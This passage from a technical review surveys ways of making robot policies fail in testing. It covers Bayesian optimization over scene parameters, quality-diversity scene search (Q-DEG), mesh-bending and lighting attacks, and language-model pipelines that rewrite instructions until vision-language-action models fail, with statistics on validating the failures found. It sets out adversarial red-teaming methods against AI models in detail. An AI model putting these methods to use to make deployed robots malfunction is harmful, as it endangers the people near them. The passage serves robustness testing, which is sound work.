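| 60 cm | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 0.6% |
| 100 cm | 8.1 | 3.2 | 0.07 | 0.5% |

A lamp at 35 cm has the lowest predicted score, but it is so close to the 40 cm test that the actual score is unlikely to differ much from the prediction. The search picks 20 cm instead. Suppose the arm then lifts the mug only to 9 cm, which is a failure with a score of −1. Refitting the model to all three scores lowers the prediction for a lamp at 30 cm from 3.1 to 0.4 and puts the edge of the failure region at about 28 cm. The 28 cm estimate depends on the assumed length scale, so the tester would need to check it with another run.

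Other rules balance the two aims differently. Akazaki and colleagues choose the scenario with the highest predicted chance of failure (the last column of the table), although they note that optimization specialists consider this rule impractical. In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (2018), Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues choose the scenario with the lowest value of μ minus a multiple of σ. Both rules would also pick 20 cm here, if the second uses a multiple of 2.

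### Test counts against random search

Ghosh and colleagues compared Bayesian optimization with random sampling on simulated controllers, giving each method the same number of tests and repeating every comparison ten times. In the first experiment, a car had to stop before an obstacle while receiving 100 inaccurate readings of the obstacle's position. With 250 tests, Bayesian optimization found more collisions than random sampling. In the second, a simulated robot reached for a target under six sources of uncertainty. With 200 tests, random sampling found no failures in three of the ten repeats.

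Their main contribution was to fit a separate Gaussian process to each part of a requirement. "And" and "or" in a requirement put kinks in the combined score, but a Gaussian process with a standard kernel assumes the score is smooth. On a simple test function with three kinks, separate models found the minimum in about five steps in all 15 repeats. A single model needed over 35 steps and missed the minimum in five of the repeats.

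The difference also showed up on a controller that drives a car up a hill. In 200 tests, separate models found far more failures than random sampling, but a single model found fewer, so a badly fitted surrogate can be worse than none. However, random sampling found only mild failures. Its worst failure averaged −0.04, against −0.39 for the single model and −0.54 for separate models.

A more recent comparison comes from Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*. They tested a simulated car with a neural network controller and searched for positions of three obstacles that would make it crash. The averages over 20 repeats, which Elimelech and colleagues first released in a 2024 preprint, were:

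| Method | Scenes tested before the first crash | Controller steps simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimization | 123 | 7,901 |
| Meta-planning, best version | 89 | 4,524 |

Meta-planning, the paper's own method, keeps a tree of the scenes it has simulated. It picks one, moves some of its obstacles, and simulates only the part of the run that the change affects, so the last column is the fairer measure of effort.

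Random sampling needed 182 scenes on average to find a crash, which implies that about 0.5% of random scenes cause one. At that rate, Bayesian optimization needed about a third fewer tests, a modest gain. Elimelech and colleagues used a software package with its default settings, so a tuned version might have done better. But they also had to help the search by fixing the number of obstacles in advance, replacing the obstacles' coordinates with distance along the track and closeness to its right edge, and using the distance to a collision as the score.

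### Bayesian optimization on VLA models

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) searched for spotlight settings that make SmolVLA, a small VLA model, fail in simulation. They varied the light's hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam angle. Each search ran 300 trials, with the first 50 chosen at random. The score combined whether the policy failed with the distance between the gripper's path under the spotlight and its path in normal light, averaged over several episodes.

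| Task set | Success in normal light | Random spotlights | Spotlight found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% |

These results show that the model is fragile, but they are weak evidence that the search helped. The random condition drew a new spotlight for every episode, so its figures are averages over many lights, while the last column is for the worst light out of 300. Keeping the worst of 300 random lights might also have brought success close to zero. Success still fell to 0% when Watanabe and colleagues removed any one of the three parts of the score, which also suggests that failures were easy to find.

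They replaced the Gaussian process with a tree-structured Parzen estimator because Gaussian processes slow down as trials accumulate. The estimator compares the settings of the best trials so far with those of the rest and proposes settings typical of the best. The slowdown matters over many thousands of trials, but fitting a Gaussian process to 300 points takes seconds, and each of their trials took about one to three minutes.

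Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested the VLA model π0 on a physical robot arm. They ran three tasks in every valid combination of 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera positions, for a total of 2,331 trials. They then used the recorded results to simulate a surrogate model choosing the tests. After 30 random trials, the surrogate chose the scenarios that would most reduce its uncertainty. It typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials, out of a budget of 100, to predict performance as accurately as a model fitted to random trials.

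At about a minute per trial, that saves 20 to 40 minutes per task. The aim was to map the policy's performance everywhere, so the result doesn't show how much faster a search would find failures.

### Where the method strains

Most VLA tests end in a plain success or failure, which gives the surrogate much less information than a score. Liao and colleagues graded progress instead. In a task where the robot had to put a block in a lidded pot, lifting the lid earned 2 points, grabbing the block 4.5 and dropping it in the pot 6. Such a scale measures progress on the task but not harm to anything else.

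Another solution is a classification surrogate, which predicts the chance of failure directly. Bayesian safety validation, the method that Moss and colleagues applied to the runway detector, fits a Gaussian process to pass-or-fail results. Kanwal and colleagues use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. With enough simulated tests, the tester can also use success rates. *ROBOGATE* (2026) spread 20,000 tests of two robot arms evenly over eight parameters, then ran 10,000 more in the areas where between 30% and 70% of tests had succeeded.

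A second problem is that runs of the same scenario can differ. If the lift height in the worked example varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 cm, ν is 4. The prediction for the lamp at 40 cm, which scored +3, then becomes 3.7, because the formula treats part of the low score as noise. Averaging four rollouts per scenario cuts ν to 1 but takes four tests. Averages can also hide failures. If the arm lifts the mug to 15 cm nine times and leaves it on the table once, the average score is +3.5, although the policy fails 10% of the time. The failure rate is a better target for the search in such cases.

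When many parameters vary, almost any two scenarios are unlike each other. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1 and ℓ is 0.3, two scenarios a typical distance apart have a correlation of about 0.4 when one parameter varies. With 25 parameters, as in the scenes of Zhao and colleagues, the correlation is about 10⁻¹⁰, so one test gives almost no information about the rest of the space.

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, describe three remedies:

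- Local search regions: the search fits several Gaussian processes, each to a small region that grows when the search finds better points there and shrinks when it doesn't.
- Random embeddings: the search varies a few combined parameters instead of all of them.
- Expert priors: a person indicates in advance where failures are likely.

Searching through an embedding can find fewer failures. In the braking experiment of Ghosh and colleagues, the search over all 100 readings found the most collisions, and the results got worse the more they compressed the space. Shahrooei and colleagues reduce the computation needed for each test by letting the search choose between fast and accurate simulators, based on how much information each would give per unit of computation.

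The smoothness assumption also fails when a small change makes the policy reach for a different object, because the score then jumps. *PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) divides the space into boxes and fits a separate model to each, which handles such jumps better than one model of the whole space.

Objects and words are the hardest to handle, because the standard kernel needs distances and there is no scenario halfway between a can and a sponge. A tester can run a separate search for each object, but the searches then share no information. Decision trees avoid the problem by splitting on the type of object. Liao and colleagues had to combine a few camera positions with a grid of object positions, and they got their best results with a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty.

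An instruction has no natural scale. A text embedding like the one in RoboMD gives a distance between two sentences, but most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence a person could give the robot. A search over wording therefore also needs a way to write new instructions.

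## How are scenes and instructions generated to make a robot fail?

Simulators can build a scene from a list of numbers, and language models can write new instructions. Several groups have connected such generators to a search, so that each new scene or instruction depends on how the robot handled earlier ones. A search that looks only for the highest failure rate tends to keep finding the same weakness. Some of these methods therefore use quality diversity, which keeps the worst failure found in each of many kinds of scenario.

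### One failure of each kind

Suppose the mug policy fails in 90% of rollouts when the handle points away from the arm, in 60% when the lamp is low, and in 50% when a bowl stands beside the mug. A search that maximizes the failure rate moves towards scenes with the handle pointing away and stays there, because even the hundredth such scene scores higher than the first scene that shows a different fault. The developer ends up with many examples of the same fault.

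Quality diversity sorts scenes into an archive, a table with one cell for each kind of scenario. The tester could divide the handle directions into eight sectors and the lamp heights into five bands, which makes 40 cells. Each round of the search then has four steps:

1. Take a scene from the archive and change it a little.
2. Run the policy in the new scene and estimate its failure rate.
3. Work out which cell the new scene belongs to.
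4. Store it if that cell is empty, or if it has a higher failure rate than the scene already there.

The aim is to maximize the sum of the failure rates over all cells. A second scene with a 90% failure rate adds nothing to a cell that already holds one, while a scene with a 60% failure rate adds 0.6 if its cell is empty. The stored scenes also help the search find new failures, because a scene with a mild failure may be one small change away from a serious one that the search would not have reached from its starting point.

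The tester's choice of cells determines which failures count as different. Each cell in this archive covers one combination of handle direction and lamp height, so the search keeps a failure involving the bowl beside the mug only if it is the worst one in its cell.

Zhao and colleagues found that when a search only maximized a VLA model's failures, it returned scenes clustered around a few arrangements. Similarly, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* that a reinforcement learning agent rewarded only for making a robot fail tends to settle on a few repetitive instructions.

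### Searching 25 numbers

Zhao and colleagues apply quality diversity to scenes in a method called Q-DEG. They tested it on ten pick-and-place tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, with three VLA models: π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Each scene is described by 25 numbers: ten for the positions of objects on the table, six for the camera's position and angle, three for the light's position, and six for the colours of the table and reflections.

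An algorithm called CMA-ES generates new scenes. It draws eight at a time from a bell-shaped distribution over the 25 numbers, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the scenes that scored best. The first distribution is narrow and centred on the benchmark's own scene.

Some of the resulting scenes no longer fit the instruction. If the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, a random shift can put the bowl at the far end of the table. A repair step then finds the smallest change to the scene that makes it fit the instruction again, in this example by moving the objects close together. Larger changes lower the scene's score more, so the search learns to propose scenes that need little repair.

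A scene's score is the policy's failure rate over four rollouts, except that a scene in which all four fail scores zero. Zhao and colleagues chose this rule because they later train the model on its own successes, which a scene of pure failure cannot supply. The rule has a large effect on what the search finds. If the true failure chance in a scene is f, the average score is

f − f⁴

because four failures in a row, which have probability f⁴, score 0 instead of 1. This average peaks at a failure chance of about 63%. A scene in which the policy fails 95% of the time has an average score of 0.14, which is lower than that of a scene in which it fails 20% of the time. Q-DEG therefore collects scenes at the edge of a model's ability and tends to throw away those in which the model almost always fails. Some of the discarded scenes may be impossible for any robot, but others could be the most dangerous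 ones.

### Cells made from the model's own activations

Q-DEG treats two scenes as different if they lead to different activations in the model's last hidden layer at the start of a rollout. These activations are the numbers the network computes just before it produces a movement. Q-DEG uses them instead of cells that a person defined, such as bands of lamp height.

These lists contain between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize many numbers with a few, reduces each list to two numbers, which place the scene in a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The two numbers keep only about half of the variation, so scenes that the model processes quite differently can share a cell, and the archive keeps only one scene per cell. The budget of 3,200 rollouts is enough for 800 scenes, so at least 92% of the 10,000 cells stay empty.

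Each scene gets four rollouts, so many scenes have the same failure rate, and rewarding only new records would give the search little to learn from. Each cell therefore has a threshold that starts at zero, and the reward is the scene's failure rate minus that threshold. The threshold rises by a tenth of that difference whenever a scene beats it. The first scene with a 75% failure rate in a cell gets a reward of 0.75, the second 0.675 and the fifth 0.49. By then, a scene with a 50% failure rate in an empty cell gets a larger reward, so the search moves on.

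### Usable scenes and total failures

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with three other ways of choosing scenes, all with 3,200 rollouts. They counted the usable scenes, in which the model failed in some but not all of the four rollouts.

- Random sampling close to the benchmark's own scenes gave little variety, and few failures on the two stronger models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.
- CMA-ES on failure rate alone found about as many usable scenes as Q-DEG on the two weaker models, but they resembled each other more. On π0.5, the hardest model to break, Q-DEG found more.
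- Uniform sampling over the full range of every parameter found on average 0 usable scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5.

Uniform sampling did find failures, despite its count of zero. Its scenes were so far from the training data that the models mostly failed every time, and the count excludes scenes where they always fail. It was a poor source of training examples here, but it would have shown a tester almost immediately that π0-FAST can fail.

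A failure count from four rollouts is also noisy. π0.5 had failed at least once in four attempts on every scene that the random method collected, so its recorded success rate could not exceed 75%. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same model on a held-out fifth of these scenes, it succeeded 77.4% of the time, so some of the scenes had been collected because of an unlucky run.

### Training on the found scenes

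For each usable scene, Zhao and colleagues kept the shortest successful rollout and trained the model to imitate it, mixing in 10% of the original training data so that the model would not forget the default tasks. They then tested the models on the default tasks and on held-out scenes from each method:

| Test scenes | π0-FAST, before → after | OpenVLA-OFT, before → after | π0.5, before → after |
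|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| Found by random sampling | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| Found by failure-only search | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
| Found by Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

Success rose on every set of hard scenes, by as much as 43.8 points. For all three models, training on Q-DEG's scenes also gave higher average success across the four sets than training on the other methods' scenes. The margin over failure-only search was 10.6 points for π0-FAST, 14.4 for OpenVLA-OFT and only 1.7 for π0.5. The results include no measure of variation across repeated training runs.

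Training on Q-DEG's scenes roughly tripled the failure rate on the default tasks, from 1.6% to 4.4% for π0.5 and from 3.2% to 10.4% for π0-FAST. Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how often hard scenes occur in real use. For π0.5, success fell by 2.8 points on the default tasks and rose by 43.8 on Q-DEG's scenes, so training helps overall if such scenes make up more than 6% of use. For π0-FAST, success fell by 7.2 points and rose by 1.3, so they would have to make up about 85%. Zhao and colleagues write that Q-DEG caused less forgetting than the other methods. This is true for two of the models, but OpenVLA-OFT lost 1.4 points after training on the random scenes and 2.4 after training on Q-DEG's.

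The trained models also ran on a physical Kinova arm. After training only in simulation, π0.5 had to reach either a bowl at the centre of the table or a bowl next to a plate, with 20 trials for each model and task. In the second task, the untreated model often moved to an empty spot to the upper right of the bowl, and the model trained on the failure-only scenes often ended up to the bowl's lower right. The model trained on Q-DEG's scenes moved the gripper to the correct bowl more consistently. A trial counted as a success once the gripper was around the bowl's rim, so the experiment doesn't test whether the arm can lift the bowl.

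### Bending objects and turning them over

Q-DEG moves objects but never changes their shape. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for small shape changes that make a policy fail. Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. The simulator represents each object as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. The method fixes some points of the mesh, called anchors, and moves others, called handles. Software then bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit.

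A person can choose the handle points, or a vision-language model can propose them from pictures of the object and a description of the task. The search tests a group of bent versions of the object, keeps those with the lowest success rates, and changes a random subset of their handle points to make the next group. It looks for the worst shape of one object at a time and doesn't keep an archive.

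The tested policies were specialists, not VLA models. Contact-GraspNet, a network that predicts where to grip, lost an average of 76.3% of its success across 22 household objects, so a success rate of 80% would fall to about 19%. Policies for plugging in a connector lost between 67% and 78%, and a policy for opening drawers lost 98.9% when a person chose the handle points. When Goel and colleagues limited the average distance that the handle points could move, the losses were still between 43% and 61%.

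Random bending alone caused much of this drop. With the same handle points, it reduced Contact-GraspNet's success by 65.1%, so the search added about 11 points to the reduction.

The team 3D-printed some of the shapes and tested them on real arms:

| Object | Original shape | Shape found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Plug, first shape | 90% | 22.5% |
| Plug, second shape | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% |
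| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% |

The plug results come from 40 trials per shape and match the simulator's predictions of 25% and 45% fairly well. Further training on the first shape raised real success on that shape to 90%, and further training on the second raised real success on that one to 82.5%. In simulation, though, the policy trained on the first shape dropped from 96% to 87.5% success on the original plug.

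*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) kept object shapes fixed and searched for object orientations, lighting and table patterns that would make the robot fail. Three angles describe how an object is turned, and four numbers give the position, spread and brightness of a light. Two more give the position of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the tabletop. CMA-ES searched each group separately, testing ten settings in each of 50 rounds. The score measured how far the robot's movements departed from its normal ones, with a large bonus if the task failed, because a robot can take an unusual path and still succeed.

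The average failure rates over four sets of LIBERO tasks were:

| Model | Normal scenes | Object turned, random → searched | Light, random → searched | Picture on table, random → searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% → 83% | 38% → 63% | 33% → 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% → 68% | 26% → 48% | 21% → 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% → 88% | 12.5% → 34.5% | 14.3% → 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35% → 86% | 5% → 12% | 12% → 46% |

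The comparison favours the search because it sets an average over random settings against the worst settings found, as in the spotlight experiment of Watanabe and colleagues. Still, the search clearly moved towards worse settings. On one set of tasks, the failure rate of π0.5 with turned objects rose from 18% at the start to 93% after 40 rounds. When Liu and colleagues spread the final settings ten times more widely, the failure rate fell from 98% back to 18%, so the worst orientations are specific ones.

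Objects could take any orientation, including upside down. A policy cannot grip an upturned bowl by the rim in the usual way, so some of these failures may have occurred because the task was impossible. Training on the found scenes cut π0.5's worst-case failure rate for turned objects from 85.8% to 56.8%, which suggests that at least some of these tasks were feasible. The failure rate in normal scenes rose only from 4% to 5%. Liu and colleagues also produced failures with all three kinds of change on a physical arm.

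### Writing new instructions

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple loop in which GPT-4o, a vision-language model, receives a picture of the robot's surroundings and a short task name such as "turn_off_light". GPT-4o writes five lists of instructions that might confuse the robot, and a program keeps the list whose instructions differ most from each other. The robot tries every instruction in that list, and the ones it fails go into the next prompt as examples. One policy opened a drawer when told "Open the drawer" but failed on "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself".

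This loop encourages variety within each list, but nothing steers it towards kinds of wording it has not tried. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds an archive with eight cells, one for each style of instruction. The styles include slang, rare or technical words, vague adverbs such as "carefully", step-by-step directions, and a tone suited to a person. In each round of the method, called Q-DIG, GPT-4o looks at a picture of the scene and rewrites a stored instruction in a chosen style. A language model then classifies the style of the result, because it may not match the chosen one.

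On LIBERO, Q-DIG filled 97% of the style cells on average, compared with 33% for Karnik and colleagues' loop and 36% for plain paraphrases by a language model. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only Q-DIG received the list of styles used in the test.

Tong and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a language model to rewrite instructions, rewarding it when the robot fails in simulation. To stop the model from repeating itself, they change how it values its next word. According to a summary of the paper on Failure First, a website about AI failures, the method averages over possible continuations. Suppose one way of beginning an instruction has ten possible endings, one of which always makes the robot fail and nine of which never do. Another beginning has ten endings that each make it fail 60% of the time. An ordinary reward maximizer would learn the first beginning and the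 one ending that always works, because that ending has a value of 1. Averaging gives the first beginning a value of 0.1 and the second 0.6, so the model prefers the second, which leaves it many ways to make the robot fail.

### Keeping the meaning of the task

Failure on a reworded instruction shows a weakness in the robot only if the instruction still asks for the same thing. Karnik and colleagues rely on the prompt to keep the task the same. They give GPT-4o a picture and the task name to show what is possible in the scene, and require it to write instructions for that task.

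Srikanth and colleagues give GPT-4o the same kind of guidance, and they also score each instruction by p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate. The score is highest at 50% and falls to zero if the robot always fails. They reason that an instruction on which the robot sometimes succeeds probably still describes the task. In a study with 40 people, participants ranked Q-DIG's wordings as the most human-like, with an average rank of 1.67, compared with 2.10 for the paraphrases and 2.24 for the older loop's instructions. On a separate seven-point scale, Q-DIG's lead over the paraphrases was not statistically significant.

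The score is a weak check if the robot's actions depend little on the instruction. Srikanth and colleagues left out a set of LIBERO tasks that each have their own starting arrangement, because the models could solve them from the images alone. Even a nonsense instruction would pass the check on those tasks. Failure First reports that Tong and colleagues excluded π0.5 because it carried out its task even when the instruction called for no action. Such a policy would do well under any rewording search, but it might also pick up the mug when told to leave it alone. The results for π0.5 depend on the tasks, however. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks start from the same arrangement and only the instruction distinguishes them, Srikanth and colleagues found many wordings that made it fail.

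According to Failure First, Tong and colleagues filter the reworded instructions. Each must score at least 0.6 on a neural network's measure of similarity to the original, contain no more than 50 words, and be in normally formatted English. Rewordings that add demands can still pass. Promptfoo's *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility*, an entry in a catalogue of AI weaknesses, gives an example from the paper in which a reworded instruction to put milk in a basket also tells the robot to orient the carton correctly and to place it "without disturbing any other objects on the floor". A person would still put the milk in the basket, so a robot that knocks the carton over has failed. But the test then mixes weakness to new wording with weakness to added conditions.

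### How far success fell

| Search | Model and tasks | Original wording | Plain paraphrase | Searched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnik and colleagues | 3D-Diffuser, CALVIN | 90% | 66.9% | 53% |
| Karnik and colleagues | 3D-Diffuser, RLBench | 79% | – | 3% |
| Srikanth and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 90.3% | 63.9% |
| Srikanth and colleagues | π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 96.8% | 90.7% | 67.5% |
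| Srikanth and colleagues | GR00T N1.6, LIBERO-Goal | 77.0% | 28.2% | 33.7% |
| Tong and colleagues | π0, LIBERO | 93.3% | – | 5.9% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, tasks and aims differ. Q-DIG looks for instructions that make the robot fail about half the time, while Tong and colleagues reward every failure. Failure First also reports that OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 6.25%.

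Plain paraphrases hurt GR00T N1.6 slightly more than Q-DIG's wordings did, so finding this weakness did not require a search. The 3% on RLBench, a set of 18 simulated tasks, also came from GPT-4o's first attempts, without feedback from the robot. Karnik and colleagues suspect that the model tested there did so badly because its training instructions followed a fixed template.

Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, audited several other widely used training collections and also found little variety in their language. Srikanth and colleagues note that LIBERO provides one instruction per task. This lack of variety may explain why the same wordings trouble different models. Instructions that Karnik and colleagues refined against 3D-Diffuser also lowered the success of GR-1, which they had not used in the search. Failure First reports that wordings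 trained against π0 worked on OpenVLA and 3D-Diffuser as well.

Srikanth and colleagues checked four of their wordings on a physical arm that had to push a Coke can:

| Instruction | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Rewording 1 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Rewording 2 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Rewording 3 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Rewording 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

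After training on the same demonstrations paired with other Q-DIG wordings, the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 trials on the first rewording and 9 of 10 on the second. In simulation, this training raised success on unseen Q-DIG wordings from 63.9% to 88.9% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 67.5% to 73.4% for π0.5 and from 33.7% to 55.1% for GR00T N1.6. However, GR00T N1.6's success with the original wording fell from 77.0% to 64.8%. OpenVLA-OFT did better on average after training on instructions from the older loop (87.3%) than on Q-DIG's (82.1%), so more variety in style did not always give better training data.

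### What the generators cannot reach

Each generator searches only what its designers let it vary:

| Generator | What it varies | Examples of what it never tries |
|---|---|---|
| Q-DEG | Positions of objects, camera and light, and some colours | A mug of a new shape, a wet table, a bump during the run |
| Geometric red-teaming | The shape of one known object | A new kind of object, clutter around it |
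| Eva-VLA | Orientation, light or a picture on the table, one group at a time | A tipped cup under a bad light |
| Instruction searches | Wording | Any change to the scene |

A longer list of parameters would cover only the conditions that somebody thinks of adding, and it would spread the same number of rollouts over a larger space. The shape search moves the corners of the mesh's triangles but keeps the same triangles, so it can bend or thicken a mug's handle but can't add a second handle or make a hole. Photo-editing tools and video models can show a robot objects that are in no simulator's library, but the resulting scenes may not be physically possible.

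The searches over wording depend on what a language model tends to write. Real users mumble, stop halfway, correct themselves ("the red one, no, the other one") or mix two languages, and none of Q-DIG's eight styles covers this. Its 97% coverage means only that it found an instruction for almost every style on its list. The same language model wrote the instructions and sorted them into styles, so a kind of phrasing it rarely produces could be missing without any sign in the results. Tong and colleagues' filters deliberately remove some unusual input, such as text with non-English symbols.

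None of these searches varies the scene and the wording together. A policy may still pick up a mug when the lamp is lowered, or when "pick up the mug" is reworded as "grab the cup", but fail when both changes occur at once. Q-DEG would miss that failure because it keeps the instruction fixed, and Q-DIG because it doesn't move the lamp.

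## When is a failure found by search a real failure?

A search returns a list of scenes and instructions in which the policy failed. Some of these failures would not happen in real use, and others would not be the policy's fault. A reported failure can be false for six reasons:

| Reason | Mug example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible scene | The mug stands beyond the arm's reach | A person tries the task by steering the arm remotely |
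| Changed task | The new wording asks for "the cup", and a paper cup stands beside the mug | People who haven't seen the original instruction explain what the new one asks for |
| Outside the operating domain | A green spotlight is the only light, and the robot is meant for home kitchens | The tester compares the scene with the declared domain |
| Simulator artifact | The gripper's finger passes through the handle | The tester rebuilds the scene with a real robot |
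| Wrong verdict | The arm lifts the mug, but the gripper hides it from the checker's camera | A person watches the recording |
| Chance | The policy drops the mug three times in four here, but would drop it 30 times in 100 | The tester runs the scene again |

Generators can prevent some of these. For example, Q-DEG's repair step moves objects back to where the instruction makes sense. Impossible scenes are harder to rule out, because a policy that fails every time may just be bad at a possible task. One success proves the scene is possible. A failure outside the operating domain doesn't count against the policy inside it, but it can help the developer decide where the domain should end.

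### Unlucky scenes

Chance is easy to overlook because the recording looks right: the robot really did drop the mug. Suppose that a search tests 800 scenes with four rollouts each, which is Q-DEG's budget, and that the policy's true failure chance is 30% in every scene. No scene is harder than any other, but the results will differ:

- Chance of three failures in four rollouts: 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 = 7.56%
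- Chance of four failures in four rollouts: 0.3⁴ = 0.81%

These add up to 8.37%, so about 67 of the 800 scenes will show three or four failures. Their average recorded failure rate is 77%, more than twice the true rate. The excess is due to chance, so a developer who studies these scenes won't find a common cause for it.

Picking the scenes with the worst results creates a selection effect, because it also favors the unluckiest ones. The remedy is to rerun every selected scene and judge it only by the new runs. Including the original rollouts would bring back the bias. If a scene fails three of its first four rollouts and then six of 20 reruns, its failure rate is 30% in the reruns but 37.5% across all 24 runs. In a simulator, the reruns also need new random seeds.

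The number of reruns depends on the difference the tester wants to detect. To separate scenes that fail 75% of the time from scenes that fail 30% of the time, the tester could use one of these rules:

| Fresh reruns per scene | Failures needed to confirm | 30% scenes confirmed by mistake | 75% scenes confirmed | Mistakes among the 67 scenes | Total reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3.1% | 63% | 2.1 | 335 |
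| 10 | 6 | 4.7% | 92% | 3.2 | 670 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.5% | 96% | 0.3 | 1,340 |

Twenty reruns per scene are enough here and add about 42% to the search's 3,200 rollouts. Measuring a scene's failure rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 reruns.

Reruns help most when a few hard scenes are hidden among many ordinary ones. Suppose 20 of the 800 scenes fail 90% of the time and the other 780 fail 30% of the time. The first four rollouts select about 19 of the hard scenes and 65 ordinary ones, so fewer than one in four of the selected scenes is hard. After 20 reruns of each selected scene, the 19 hard scenes remain, along with an average of 0.3 ordinary ones.

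The reruns test whether a scene is unusually hard. The original failures still count even if it isn't. A policy that drops the mug 30% of the time in every scene has a serious problem, but changing the lamp or the handle direction won't fix it.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Rerunning a failure in a simulator can't show that it is a simulator artifact, because the artifact will usually appear again. Several groups have therefore compared predicted failures with trials on real robots.

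Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predict failures without running the policy under the changed conditions at all. Their method, RoboART, has three steps:

1. An image generator edits 100 camera images from the start of normal runs, following a prompt such as "add a person close to the table". A vision-language model discards edits that don't show the requested change.
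2. The policy's network turns each edited image into an embedding, and a program measures its distance from the embeddings of the most similar training images.
3. An image counts as an anomaly if this distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that are not anomalies.

The threshold is set so that the method gives the correct success rate for the policy in normal conditions. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time there, about 35% of the normal images count as anomalies.

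Majumdar and colleagues tested two grasping policies on a real arm under 12 changes: three light colours, three table colours, four added objects, a person near the table and a different table height. They ran at least 20 trials per policy and change, more than 500 in total. RoboART's ranking of the changes correlated with the real ranking at 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. It correctly predicted that the new table height would reduce success much more than the person's presence. The new height cut one policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

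The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues consider this roughly the noise to expect from 20 trials. But that noise alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points, so the first figure is close to the best possible and the second is about twice as large.

RoboART can't detect changes that a camera doesn't show, such as a heavier mug. Its edits can also be unrealistic. A change of lighting leaves the shadows as they were, and the overhead and wrist cameras can show the same added object with different shapes. People chose the 12 changes in advance, so the trials show that the method can rank kinds of change, but not whether the single worst image would lead to a real failure.

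### A video model as the simulator

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind replaced the simulator's physics with Veo 2, a video generator they fine-tuned on robot recordings. Given the current images from four cameras and the robot's next movements, Veo 2 generates the images that should follow. The policy responds with new movements, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

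The team compared eight versions of a VLA model on five tasks for a two-armed robot, with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately. To test unfamiliar scenes, the team edited the starting image and rebuilt the edited scene on a real table. The simulator predicted that the best version would be harmed least by an added soft toy, more by a coloured cloth, and most by a new object to pick up. Real trials produced the same order, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

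The simulator predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes, so some of the simulated failures would not happen on the real robot. In one generated video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

The team also looked for dangerous behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, selected generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both behaviours happened again when the team rebuilt the scenes with props and ran the real robot. These results are the most relevant for a search because they concern individual failures. But they are only examples, and Choromanski and colleagues do not say how many predicted failures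 did not recur.

### A correlation of 0.911

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, build a simulated copy of a real scene from a single video. They ran up to five policies on each of seven tasks, in the copy and on the real robot, with 25 rollouts per task from a grid of starting positions. The correlation between simulated and real success, averaged over the tasks, was 0.911. Averaging the success rates over the policies gives a different impression:

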